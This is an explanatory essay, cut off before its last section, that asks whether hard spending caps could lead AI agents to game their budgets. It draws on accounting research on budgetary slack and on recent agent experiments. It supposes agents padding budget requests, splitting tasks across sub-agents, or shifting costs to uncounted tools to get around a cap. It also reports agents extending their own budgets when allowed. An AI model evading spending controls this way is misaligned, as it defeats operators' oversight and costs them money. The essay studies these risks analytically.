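# Will Hard Spending Caps Teach AI Agents to Game Their Budgets?

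## What is a hard spending cap, and what would count as gaming it?

A hard spending cap is a limit on what an AI agent may spend on a single task. When the agent reaches the limit, the run stops. An agent here means an AI model that works through a task over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that the model evaluates the prompt, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats this cycle until the task is complete. The model only produces text. A program outside the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, counts the spending and enforces the cap.

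Firms and governments have worked under fixed budgets for far longer than AI agents have, and accountants have long studied how people get around them. Whether agents will do the same depends partly on what a task costs, how a cap measures that cost, and what an agent could gain by getting around the cap.

### Why the same task costs different amounts

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than an English word. They charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). Microsoft, in a post about its cost-control system TokenOps, calculates the cost of a run by multiplying each call's input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding up the results for all calls to the model. The number of calls depends on how many steps the agent takes in sequence and how many sub-agents (agents that do part of the task) it starts in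 parallel.

The cost of a run grows faster than its length, because the harness usually sends the whole history again with every call. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Ten steps then send 110,000 input tokens in total, and twenty steps send 420,000. Providers discount text they have recently processed, but they still charge for the tokens from an early mistake each time the harness resends them.

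Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the extreme case, runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold in cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

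Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a single model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from the same test. The costs of identical reruns had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs are roughly lognormal, about two in three runs fall within a factor of 1.34 of the typical cost, and the most expensive of four runs costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues measured. The thirtyfold gaps are in the tail of the distribution, where caps are meant to limit spending.

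### How a hard cap works

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) contains working code for a per-task cap. Each request to the model goes through these steps:

1. Count the input tokens in the request.
2. Work out the most the request could cost, pricing every input token at the highest input rate and assuming that the reply runs to its maximum length.
3. Add that figure to what the run has already spent or reserved. If the total exceeds the cap, refuse the request. Otherwise reserve the money and send it.
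4. When the reply arrives, read off the actual token counts and record the true cost.
5. Return the rest of the reservation to the balance.

The guide's example is a customer-support ticket with a cap of $0.02. The prices are invented. Per million tokens, ordinary input costs $4, input that the provider has already cached costs $2, input that it newly writes to the cache costs $8, and output costs $20. The request has 1,200 input tokens and the reply may run to 250, so the harness reserves

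(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.

The actual reply is 200 tokens long. Of the input, 300 tokens turn out to be ordinary, 400 cached and 500 newly written to the cache, which gives

(300 × $4 + 400 × $2 + 500 × $8 + 200 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0100.

The harness returns $0.0046. The agent then wants to write a second version of its answer, which could again cost up to $0.0146.

| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Free |
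|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $0.0200 |
| First request goes out | $0 | $0.0146 | $0.0054 |
| First reply arrives | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100 |
| Harness refuses second request | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100 |

The run ends with half its money unspent. A second reply that cost the same as the first would have used exactly what was left, but a reply's cost isn't known in advance, so the harness has to reserve the most it could cost. In exchange, spending cannot exceed the cap as long as the reservation is a true upper bound. If a request breaks off and its cost is uncertain, the harness keeps the reservation and permanently blocks the run.

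All of this applies only to the costs counted by the meter, the rule that decides what goes against the cap. OpenAI's example counts only model tokens, so the budget excludes storage and any separate fee for a web search that the provider hosts. The unit matters too. Docker's *Budget* documents a similar feature that lets a developer cap a run in dollars, tokens or working time. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, so nearly all of a token cap would have gone to what the agent read, while about half of a dollar cap would have gone to what it wrote.

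Other hard caps are less strict about the last request. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates Anthropic's version, which checks total spending between requests and lets a request finish even if it exceeds the cap. To show how a run pauses, Avilla deliberately set a research agent's cap far too low, at ten cents, and the agent stopped at $0.12. Its files and conversation stayed intact, and after Avilla raised the cap to $5, it resumed and finished at $1.83. This still counts as a hard cap because the software stops the run whatever the model does. If an operator raises the cap every time a run pauses, the cap is softer in practice.

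### Soft limits and monthly limits

A soft limit is one the agent can exceed. Under Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a number of tokens and the model uses a running countdown to pace itself. The model may go over if stopping would do more harm than finishing. Anthropic calls this a "soft hint, not a hard cap".

The countdown also measures something different from the bill, so a model can pace itself perfectly by the countdown and still cost more than the payer expected. In Anthropic's worked example, three requests send the model about 20,800 tokens and the model writes 15,000, but the countdown drops by only 19,000 because the harness resends some text and the countdown counts it only once.

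Soft and hard limits differ in what the model knows, and this bears directly on gaming. A countdown puts the budget in front of the model. The code in OpenAI's guide never mentions the budget to the model at all, and an agent that is unaware of a cap cannot plan around it. (Training could still shape its habits, if runs that hit the cap scored badly.)

Microsoft points out that a monthly cap on a team or an account acts on a total that arrives only after a runaway task has finished. OpenAI warns that limits on a whole project may not take effect immediately. Such limits are still useful as a backstop. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends layered budgets for each reasoning cycle, each task and each day, with gradual slowing before any shutdown. Company-wide limits on AI spending create temptations of their own, mostly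 for the people who hold the budgets.

### What gaming means

Gaming a budget means meeting its literal terms in a way that defeats its purpose, because doing so is rewarded. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in the right quarter. They then finished assembling the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great cost. The managers met their target and earned their bonuses, but the company made less money. Without the bonuses, they would have had little apparent reason to ship the machines unfinished.

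That last test is the useful one for agents. An agent does something "because it pays" if the behaviour appears when it benefits the agent and fades when the benefit stops, whether or not the agent consciously planned it. Three other things can look like gaming but fail this test.

Poor estimation is different from gaming. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code, then asked it to predict its own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never rose above 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. These errors look more like incompetence than deceit, and padding a budget would mean guessing too high.

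Software faults can be easier to mistake for gaming. Microsoft's engineers gave a run a $2 cap and two agents, one to do research and one to summarise it. Each agent's process kept its own count of spending, starting at zero, so the pair could spend $4 while every check passed. From outside, this looks just like someone splitting a job in two to get under a limit, but neither agent had arranged it. The engineers fixed the bug by moving the count into one shared ledger. If an agent had learned to start second processes because the count began again at zero, it would have been using the same bug to game the cap.

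The hardest case is the honest safety margin. A request for money can have three parts:

request = expected cost + safety margin + budgetary slack

The safety margin is an honest allowance for uncertainty. Budgetary slack is the amount a requester knowingly asks for beyond its expected need plus that margin. In Smékal's data, a forecast for an unfamiliar task, based on one trial run costing eleven cents, had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of settings (a setting being a particular wording of the task at a particular level of thinking effort). So an agent that expects to spend $1.00 and asks for $1.90 may be honest. If it asks for $3.00 on the same information, $1.10 of that is slack.

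The 1.9 figure is specific to five coding tasks and one model, and it shrinks as knowledge improves. An agent that knew the typical cost exactly, and faced only the variation between reruns, would need about 1.5 times that cost to stay within budget nine times in ten. An observer who sees only the request therefore cannot tell margin from slack. Telling them apart requires some evidence of what the requester privately expected, or an experiment that tests whether the request changes when the payoff does.

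### The conditions for gaming, in people and in agents

In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, Stevens (2002) uses earlier accounting research to identify when subordinates build slack into budgets. They do so when they gain from slack because superiors judge their performance against the budget, when they know more than their superiors about what the job needs, and when they have the opportunity to create slack, typically through a say in setting the budget.

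Stevens built the first condition into an experiment. Students did a simple decoding task, set their own output targets, and earned $1.35 a round plus five cents for every unit above the target. Slack here meant promising too little, the counterpart of asking for too much in a spending budget. The most profitable target was zero, but the students set theirs well above that. The conditions therefore make slack profitable but not inevitable. Slack can also be useful: Stevens cites work in which it absorbs shocks in an uncertain business, and field research suggesting that superiors sometimes allow it to encourage innovation.

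The first condition, gain, is the least obvious in an agent, which receives no bonus and keeps no unspent tokens. But it may tend to finish tasks, and a bigger budget makes finishing more likely. In training, the gain could be a higher score. Reinforcement learning reinforces behaviour that scores well, so it would encourage padding budget requests if a generous request raises the chance of success and loses no points. This is one of several ways a cap could change a model's behaviour, and it depends on how the developer scores the runs.

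An operator with good logs could plausibly know more about the cost of a task than the agent about to start it, reversing the usual assumption that the agent holds the private knowledge. Bai and colleagues found that models forecast their own costs badly, while in Smékal's study a single trial run cut the median forecast error from 161% to 36%, though the two studies measured accuracy differently. The operator's advantage may not last, since the models Bai and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and forecasts improved with newer generations within the Claude Sonnet line. An agent also learns about a job by doing it. Halfway through, it may be able to tell that little work remains when the harness has only a token count.

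How much room an agent has to game its cap depends mostly on the harness. In the examples from OpenAI and Avilla, the developer sets the cap without consulting the agent, so the agent has no request to pad. But Avilla also suggests letting a supervising program decide whether to raise the cap of a paused run. If that program asks the agent how much more it needs, the agent can pad its answer. The agent may also have ways around the cap from the start, such as launching sub-agents or using tools whose usage isn't counted. Anthropic's cap counts sub-agents' tokens towards the same total, which rules out the first method.

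Four distortions are familiar from firms and governments, and each needs a different opening:

- Padding is asking for more than the job honestly needs. The agent must have some influence over its budget.
- Task splitting is dividing one job into parts so that each part falls under its own limit. It works only where the cap attaches to the part and nobody adds up the whole.
- Cost shifting is charging work to an account or resource that the cap does not count, like the hosted web search in OpenAI's example.
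- Spending leftovers means using up a balance because it would otherwise lapse. In organisations the ratchet, the practice of setting the next budget from past spending, makes this worse: a department that saves money this year gets less the next. An agent whose balance simply disappears at the end of a run loses nothing by leaving it unspent, unless someone uses that run's spending to set the next cap.

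## How much do people pad budgets, and what restrains them?

Managers can pad their budgets only if they have a say in them, and companies routinely give them one. Accountants call this participative budgeting. Head office consults unit managers because they usually know their costs better, and honest answers help it plan.

### What managers report

*Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) recounts Schiff and Lewin's 1970 argument that managers can best reach their personal goals with slack in their budgets, and will therefore try to get it. Onsi found strong support for this in 1973, when 80% of the middle managers in his sample said they bargained for slack. Top managers told him they knew at least roughly how much slack the budgets held.

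Prendergast (1999), in *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, got a similar figure from 74 unit managers at four large companies. Statements implying that colleagues padded their budgets drew 84% agreement. When asked about their own cost centres, only about a quarter of the managers leaned towards agreeing, and none agreed strongly. Prendergast suspects that the answers about their own centres were less honest.

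Both surveys suggest that padding is common, but neither shows how much money it involves. Working that out would require a record of what each manager privately expected to spend.

Questionnaires are also poor at predicting who will pad. Prendergast tested whether slack rose with managers' influence over their budgets, the weight their company put on meeting budgets, or their dependence on other departments. None of these had a significant effect across the four companies. His 25 interviews were more useful. The company with the least slack, an agricultural business, also put the most weight on the budget. Its managers said they had little room to pad because the finance department understood their costs and compared each budget with last year's and any other benchmark it could find. At a software company, managers could not propose a cost above what outside suppliers charged, because the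 company tracked those prices and could outsource the work. One of them said that anyone who came in 20% under budget would look foolish.

The questionnaires showed the most slack at a telecoms company whose top management insisted that every plant always meet or beat its cost figures. This ranking isn't entirely reliable, though, because the interviews suggested that a public utility had much more slack than its managers had admitted in the questionnaires.

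According to Prendergast, Merchant (1985) found that managers seemed more inclined to pad when a tight budget forced them into frequent tactical moves to avoid overruns. In some circumstances, though, managers with more say in their budgets padded less. Taylor (2004), in a summary of later research, also cites Merchant for the finding that slack tends to be lower where budgetary control is closer, because a company that watches its budgets notices the padding, and higher in units that have performed well.

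### Do rigid budgets cause padding?

Van der Stede (2000), in *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, surveyed 153 general managers of business units and found that those under more rigid budgetary control reported less slack but focused more on short-term results. The finding on slack runs counter to a common complaint about rigid budgets, that people who expect punishment for missing a target will negotiate an easy one. Van der Stede later compared the pattern to a game of whack-a-mole, because a company that squeezes out slack may find that its managers start boosting this year's earnings at the expense of later ones, for instance by cutting worthwhile research.

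"Rigid" control here means that superiors judge managers mainly on whether they hit the budget, usually a profit target, and a manager who misses it risks losing bonuses, resources and eventually the job. In Van der Stede's data, this kind of control seems to have prevented padding but not short-term thinking. The result is surprising because such pressure would seem to encourage padding, which he lists among the ways managers might protect themselves.

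The evidence linking tight control to less slack is stronger than the evidence linking it to a short-term outlook. Taylor notes that Van der Stede's statistical model accounted for about 25% of the variation in slack, but only 6.7% of the variation in how short-term the managers' outlook was. The managers also rated themselves, and those under tight control had good reason not to admit to slack. A single survey can't establish which came first, and companies may have tightened their control over units that already had a short-term outlook.

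There is also contrary evidence. *A Comparative Study of Alternative Indicators of Budgetary Slack* (Leavins, Omer and Vilutis, 1995) found a strong relationship between slack and tying rewards to budgets. According to Prendergast, the same study found a moderate positive relationship between budgetary pressure and slack.

These findings are easier to reconcile if rigid control does two separate things. Punishing managers who miss a budget gives them a reason to pad, while examining their requests closely makes padding harder. The agricultural company in Prendergast's study put great weight on its budgets but also checked them thoroughly, and it had the least slack. The claim that rigid budgets cause padding is therefore most plausible where the penalty is strict and nobody who understands the costs checks the request.

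A hard cap on an AI agent only enforces the spending limit; it doesn't check whether the limit was too generous. Where the agent has no influence over the cap, short-term thinking may be a more relevant danger than padding, because the agent could stay within its budget by skipping work whose absence shows only later.

Some companies may leave slack in their budgets on purpose. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, suggests that diversified firms might do this so that head office doesn't have to process detailed information about every unit. He also found that units competing through distinctive products had looser budgets, which gave them the flexibility their strategy needed.

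### The budgeting game

Unlike surveys, experiments can measure how much people pad, because the experimenter knows the true cost. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) uses a standard design that goes back to a model Antle and Eppen published in 1985. A project brings in 200 experimental dollars. Its cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 200, and only the subordinate learns it. The subordinate then requests a budget, and the superior decides whether to fund it.

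If the superior agrees, the subordinate keeps the difference between the request and the true cost, and the superior keeps whatever is left of the 200. If the superior refuses, neither earns anything from the project. The subordinate receives a salary of 100 either way.

Suppose the true cost is 80:

| Request | Superior's decision | Subordinate's gain | Superior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | Accept | 0 | 120 |
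| 130 | Accept | 50 | 70 |
| 199 | Accept | 119 | 1 |
| 199 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The subordinate knows the cost exactly and needs no safety margin, so every dollar above 80 is slack. The available slack is 120, and a request for 130 takes 50 of it, or 42%. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid one real dollar for every five experimental ones. If they picked the round in the table, a successful request for 130 was worth $10 more than an honest request.

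A purely selfish subordinate would ask for nearly 200, and a purely selfish superior would agree, since a profit of 1 is better than nothing. Real people depart from both predictions.

Other experimenters, like Stevens with his decoding task, use output targets instead of costs. They measure slack as the percentage by which the promised output falls short of what the subordinate could expect to produce.

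### When nobody can refuse the request

In the simplest version of the game, headquarters approves every request and never learns the true cost. A selfish subordinate would always ask for the maximum. Evans and colleagues tested this in 2001 and found that people often asked for less. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reports that participants gave up money to make honest or partly honest cost reports, and that they did not lie more when lying paid more. If they had cared only about money, a bigger reward should have led to more padding.

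People hold back from padding partly because they care what others think of them. Stevens describes an experiment by Young, published in 1985, in which subordinates felt more social pressure to be truthful when their superior knew how much they could produce. Those who felt more pressure padded less. Young also found that how much subordinates padded depended on their attitudes to risk.

Stevens ran an experiment to separate this pressure from conscience. He had 52 students set output targets for five rounds and varied what their manager, played by the experimenter, could see. In the last round, slack averaged 41% overall. It was 36% when the manager saw both the student's target and previous output, 26% when he saw only the target, and 60% when he saw neither. Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically reliable, so it may be noise that slack was higher when the manager saw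 both than when he saw only the target.

Students whose manager saw nothing cared less about his opinion of them. On a seven-point scale, they rated its importance at 2.8 on average, compared with 4.5 among students whose manager saw everything. But both groups considered padding about equally unethical.

Ethical concern was still a limited restraint. When the manager saw nothing, average slack rose over the five rounds as more students chose the maximum.

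### When the superior can refuse

The most obvious economic restraint is a manager's right to reject a budget. To test it, Schatzberg and Stevens paired 96 MBA students. In each pair, a producer proposed an output budget to a manager, who earned more when the budget and the output were higher. The students played both roles over at least 40 rounds. When managers had to accept the budget, slack averaged 82% for producers new to the role and 91% for experienced ones. When managers could reject it, the averages were 38% and 40%.

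Self-interest alone can explain this drop. A producer who makes little effort produces six units on average. If the budget is four units, the manager can expect to earn 50 cents, the same amount the manager and producer each receive if the budget is rejected. Any lower budget would leave the manager worse off than rejecting it. A selfish producer would therefore propose four, giving a slack of 2/6, or 33%. The real producers padded slightly more than that.

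Managers tolerated the extra padding because they benefited from it. Producers chose between high and low effort, and managers could not observe the choice. Managers who allowed more slack expected more effort and, on average, got it. The behaviour in the experiment gave managers an expected 59 cents a round, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been selfish, and producers earned no less. Schatzberg and Stevens conclude that an organisation may do better not to control visible padding too tightly when its members can hide low effort. Like Van der Stede's result, theirs suggests that pressure on behaviour a superior can see may worsen behaviour that is harder to see.

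Refusing a budget also has a cost. Managers rejected about a third of the budgets in this experiment. In the game that Douthit and Stevens used, a refusal forfeits the project's entire profit, yet superiors in their first experiment refused between 22% and 34% of requests, depending on the condition.

### Does a right to refuse drive out honesty?

People may stop seeing a budget request as an ethical choice when the other side can refuse it. Rankin, Schwartz and Young tested this in 2008, in work that Douthit and Stevens set out to re-examine. Some subordinates had to state the project's cost, so padding it meant lying. Others proposed how to divide the profit, and could take just as much money without saying anything false. When the subordinate's decision was final, those who had to state the cost took less extra money than those who proposed a split. When the superior could refuse, this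 difference disappeared. Questionnaire answers suggested that subordinates then saw the exchange as a negotiation.

Douthit and Stevens suspected that a sense of fairness had got in the way. An honest subordinate hands the whole profit to the superior. A subordinate who can see how much the superior is making may feel entitled to a share, and can get one only by padding. Douthit and Stevens therefore ran a similar game in which every superior could refuse, but hid the superior's pay from half of the subordinates. The subordinates took the following shares of the available slack:

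| | Subordinate proposes a split | Subordinate states the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's pay visible | 56% | 49% |
| Superior's pay hidden | 61% | 41% |

When subordinates couldn't see their superior's pay, having to state the cost reduced slack by a third. When they could see it, the reduction was small and only marginally significant. Even a small reduction differs from the earlier finding of no effect, perhaps because Douthit and Stevens took the subordinate's salary out of the superior's funds, whereas the experimenters paid it in the earlier study. So subordinates can still be honest when a superior has the right to refuse their budgets. Douthit and Stevens argue that hidden pay is closer to real life, where subordinates rarely know how a project affects what their boss earns.

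In a second experiment, the superior set the subordinate's salary. Subordinates with higher salaries padded less, but the savings did not cover the higher pay. Stating the cost as a fact still greatly reduced padding.

Superiors were also more likely to refuse a request of a given size when the subordinate had presented it as a fact. They seem to have been willing to lose money to punish a lie. A subordinate who expects this has a selfish reason to lie less, so some of the apparent honesty in these experiments may be fear of refusal.

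### Shared slack and physical units

People also pad more when they have a better excuse. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012), 87 pairs of students played a manager and an assistant. The manager requested money from an imaginary headquarters that approved every request. In some pairs the manager kept all the slack, and in others the two split it equally. The experimenters adjusted the exchange rate so that a given amount of padding earned the manager the same amount in both cases.

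Managers who kept the slack padded their budgets by an average of 975 units of the experimental currency, about 81% of the slack available. Those who shared it padded by an average of 1,093 units, or about 90%. The difference is modest, and it passes the usual 5% significance threshold only because the experimenters used a one-sided test.

The managers' beliefs differed far more. When they shared the slack with the assistant, 43 out of 44 thought the assistant wanted a padded budget, compared with 3 out of 43 when they kept it all. But the managers weren't padding out of generosity. In a follow-up, they could split the slack equally or keep 80% for themselves, and they kept the 80% in 78% of cases. Church and colleagues argue that the assistant's share mainly helped managers justify padding to themselves.

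If that is right, managers should pad less without the excuse, and in a second experiment, with 45 pairs, they did. Managers could pad the budget by up to 1,257 units, which they would share with their assistants. Those who didn't know what their assistant wanted padded by 939 units on average, and those whose assistant favoured padding added 970. Those whose assistant wanted an honest report added only 473, even though they were free to ignore the assistant, who would have gained from more padding.

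The units of a budget can also affect how much people pad it. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty in budget reporting*, asked 81 students to request steel for a factory, some in dollars and others in pounds. Since headquarters knew that steel cost $1 a pound, the numbers and the payoffs were identical. Students who made requests in dollars took 93% of the available slack, and those who made them in pounds took 74%. The experimenters' explanation is that mentioning money draws people's attention to their own financial interest.

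This effect disappeared when students earned their share of the slack in counters, which they exchanged for cash in another room a few minutes later. These students took 88% of the slack whichever unit they used. The counters may have made padding feel less like taking money. But each group had only 17 to 24 students, and once again the evidence that the counters changed the effect of the units depends on a one-sided test. Requests in pounds still contained most of the available slack.

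### Which restraints are economic, and which are moral?

In these experiments, people whose pay rewarded padding took from a quarter to more than nine-tenths of the available slack. The amount depends on the restraints on the request, so there is no standard rate of padding to expect from people, let alone from agents.

Economic restraints make padding less profitable. They include the right to refuse a request and a finance department that knows the true costs. The most direct are pay schemes that reward truthful requests. Hobson and colleagues report that slack among the students in Stevens's study averaged 3.6% under such a scheme and 41.1% under the scheme that rewarded padding.

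Moral restraints can work even when the payoff stays the same. The clearest examples are the students who held back even though their manager could see nothing, and the managers who padded less because an assistant preferred honesty. Having to state a cost as a fact is also mostly a moral restraint, though it raises the risk of refusal. Reputation can be a moral restraint or a financial one. In Stevens's experiment, the manager could neither reject a target nor change anyone's pay, so the pressure was purely social. In a company, a manager known for honesty may also get better terms later.

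Moral restraints seem less dependable. Hobson and colleagues found that students whose pay rewarded padding judged it unethical on average, but still padded far more than students who had nothing to gain from it. Schatzberg and Stevens found no significant relationship between ethical concerns and slack in their longer experiment. They think the students saw so much padding while playing the manager that they came to regard it as normal. The right to refuse, by contrast, kept average slack at about 40% even among experienced producers.

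An operator can refuse an agent's request, or check it against the cost of earlier runs, without knowing the agent's motives. Asking the agent to state its expected cost as a fact would help only if the agent has some tendency to avoid false statements, and experiments on students cannot show whether it does.

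## Do AI agents change their behaviour when they are told their budget?

The students in the budgeting experiments knew what they stood to gain by padding. An agent may not know its budget at all, and if it does, it knows it as a number in its instructions. It can plan around that number only if the number affects what it does. Researchers have tested whether it does by telling some agents their budget but not others, and by setting tasks in which the best choice depends on how much the agent may spend.

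### An experiment with a placebo

The most careful comparison is *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), which covered 5,835 attempts to repair short, faulty Python programs. On each turn the agent rewrote the whole program. The harness then ran hidden tests on it and returned only the number passed.

The main experiment used 136 programs, with four runs per program in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. When the harness enforced the cap, it refused any request that might exceed it, much as OpenAI's example does. The experimenters separately varied whether the harness enforced the cap and whether the agent's instructions mentioned it. In the fifth condition, the harness enforced the cap, but instead of mentioning it, the instructions included an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, which described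 the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Tokens per run | Tokens per fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, nothing said | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

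The irrelevant sentence is a placebo, needed because adding any sentence to a model's instructions can change what the model writes. Agents that were told about the cap fixed 4.4 percentage points more programs than agents that worked under it without being told, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The irrelevant sentence raised the success rate more, by 7.2 points. Agents told their budget therefore had a success rate 2.8 points lower than agents given the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval running from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better.

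It isn't clear why an irrelevant sentence would help. Nabi and colleagues think any extra sentence might do the same, but they tried only one, and its mention of evaluations may itself have had an effect.

Other ways of announcing the budget did no better. Agents shown a countdown on every turn succeeded in 58.0% of runs, against 58.7% for those shown an irrelevant message in the same place. The success rate was 56.5% when agents were asked to plan their work within the budget, and 54.3% when they were warned that overspending would end the attempt. Each variant had only 138 runs, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. In a separate set of 18 programs, announcing a tighter cap seemed to raise success by 7.4 points, but when the experimenters repeated the comparison on the 136 programs, the announcement did 4.2 points worse than the placebo.

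The stated budget's weak effect on the agent was clearest in the runs without enforcement. The instructions gave a budget of 1,532 tokens, but the agent used 9,281 on average. In 121 of 544 runs, it continued until it hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 runs when the instructions mentioned no budget. Stating the budget coincided with slightly more success and slightly less spending, but this comparison had no placebo.

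### The work lost to the cap

Enforcing the cap without telling the agents about it lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points. All 253 failed runs in that condition hit the cap. Judging by the uncapped runs, about 109 of them would have succeeded without the cap, and the rest would have failed anyway after spending more.

The cap cut the tokens used per fixed program almost twelvefold, mainly because the harness stopped hopeless runs early. Without the cap, a quarter of the runs reached the 40,000-token ceiling, and those runs used most of the tokens. Each extra program that the agents fixed without a cap took about 47,000 tokens, which may or may not be worthwhile.

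Agents succeeded more often under looser caps. On the set of 18 programs, they succeeded 63.0% of the time with room for about one attempt, 70.8% with room for two and 82.4% with room for four. Caps also made results somewhat less repeatable, so agents were more likely to fix a program on one run and fail to fix it on the next.

The lost work matters for gaming because an agent could regain roughly that much by getting around the cap. If a developer trained agents under a cap this tight and rewarded them for fixing programs, evading the cap could raise their success rate by up to 20 percentage points.

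The experiment was narrow. It tested two small open models, and the weaker one fixed 11.1% of programs without a cap and none with one, so the finding about announcing the budget comes from a single model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test with a frontier model on larger software problems, but they had no money for cloud computing. On larger problems an agent has to decide which files to read and which tests to run, so it could make more use of knowing its budget than an agent that rewrites a short program on every turn and has little to cut.

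### A counter and an unused request tool

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on larger tasks. It used problems from SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that Bai and colleagues also used, and allowed 50,000 tokens for each. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents can't control their own spending.

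The harness added a live counter to the agent's prompt and a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent referred to the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns hardly changed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would shrink as it spent more tokens, and again saw no change.

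A model can respond to something it never mentions, so the silence proves little. The unchanged spending is better evidence, although Ramp reports it in words rather than figures and had no placebo. (A placebo matters less for a null result, unless the counter's benefit and the harm of some extra text happened to cancel out.)

Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget. The agent never used it in over 5,000 turns, even though running out meant failing the task.

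Finally, when the agent's tokens ran out, Ramp made it either extend its own budget or end the run. Ramp tested two versions of the instructions, and the consequences were the same in both. The agent continued 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the instructions presented the two options evenly.

A swing of 18 points from wording alone suggests that the agent wasn't weighing the value of further work very carefully. But wording sways people too. The students padded their steel requests more in dollars than in pounds. A high approval rate also doesn't necessarily mean the agent was greedy, because ending the run meant abandoning a task it had been told to finish. Ramp addressed the problem by giving the decision to a separate model.

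### Tasks in which the budget should change the choice

An agent may not change its behaviour when given a budget because it has no choice between cheaper and more expensive ways of working. To give agents that choice, *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sets a cost for each action in made-up units. Searching local documents costs 18, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, and a "deep research" tool 260. An agent can exceed its budget, but it then fails the task even if its answer is correct.

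In 115 of the tasks, the agent could find the answer only by using deep research, which brought the total cost to about 322 units. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. An agent that took its budget into account would start buying the research once it could afford to. GPT-5.4 bought it in none of these tasks with a budget of 202, in one with 370 and in three with 644. In most runs it used no tools.

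One of these tasks asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 units. It used 228 searching the local documents and the web, then gave up. It had 252 left, but the research that led to the answer (Marvel) required 260. Giving up was sensible at that point, but GPT-5.4 had made a mistake by first using so much of its budget on searches that took fewer units.

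Another 72 tasks needed only a cheap search. Here the researchers tried three models, and their average spending rose with the budget:

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Gemini never needed deep research, but used it in one of the 72 tasks on each of the two smaller budgets and in 14 on the largest. Only the size of the budget changed, so the presence of an extra sentence can't explain the increase.

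These models therefore responded to a stated budget by spending more when it was larger, but they didn't use it to work out what was worth buying. Sonnet and Gemini also exceeded the smallest budget on average. Each model attempted each task only once per budget, and all three now have more capable successors.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model six problems at once and one budget to cover them all, set at 20% or 80% of what the model normally used. The problems covered mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. In half the tests, the models had no tools and a budget of tokens. In the other half, they had tools and a budget of actions, and the harness kept showing them how many actions remained.

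The researchers also ran every problem on its own at several budget levels to see how often the model solved it, then used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. The calculated score for this ideal division was higher than the model's actual score in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting. The scores tied in the remaining combination, which was Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools.

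This is a harsh standard, because the calculation uses results that the model could not have known in advance. Comparing the first and last problems is a fairer test, because the researchers shuffled the order so that neither was easier or more valuable on average. Without tools, all six models in the main comparison did worse on the last problem than on the first, at both budget levels. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. The models seem to have used much of their budget on whatever came first and then run short.

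With tools, models differed greatly in how well they divided their budgets, and general ability did not predict how well a model did this. On abstract reasoning with the tighter budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 problems out of six, when it could have solved 4.92 with the best division of its budget. Opus 4.8 solved 3.77 out of a possible 3.88. Human annotators found that Opus and three other models often changed their strategy in response to what they learned as they worked, while GPT-5.5 never did so substantially.

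Every model in this study was told its budget, so the results can't show whether this information helped. Some frontier models used it poorly, while Opus 4.8 came close to the ideal in several of the tests with tools.

### Limits that an agent can count

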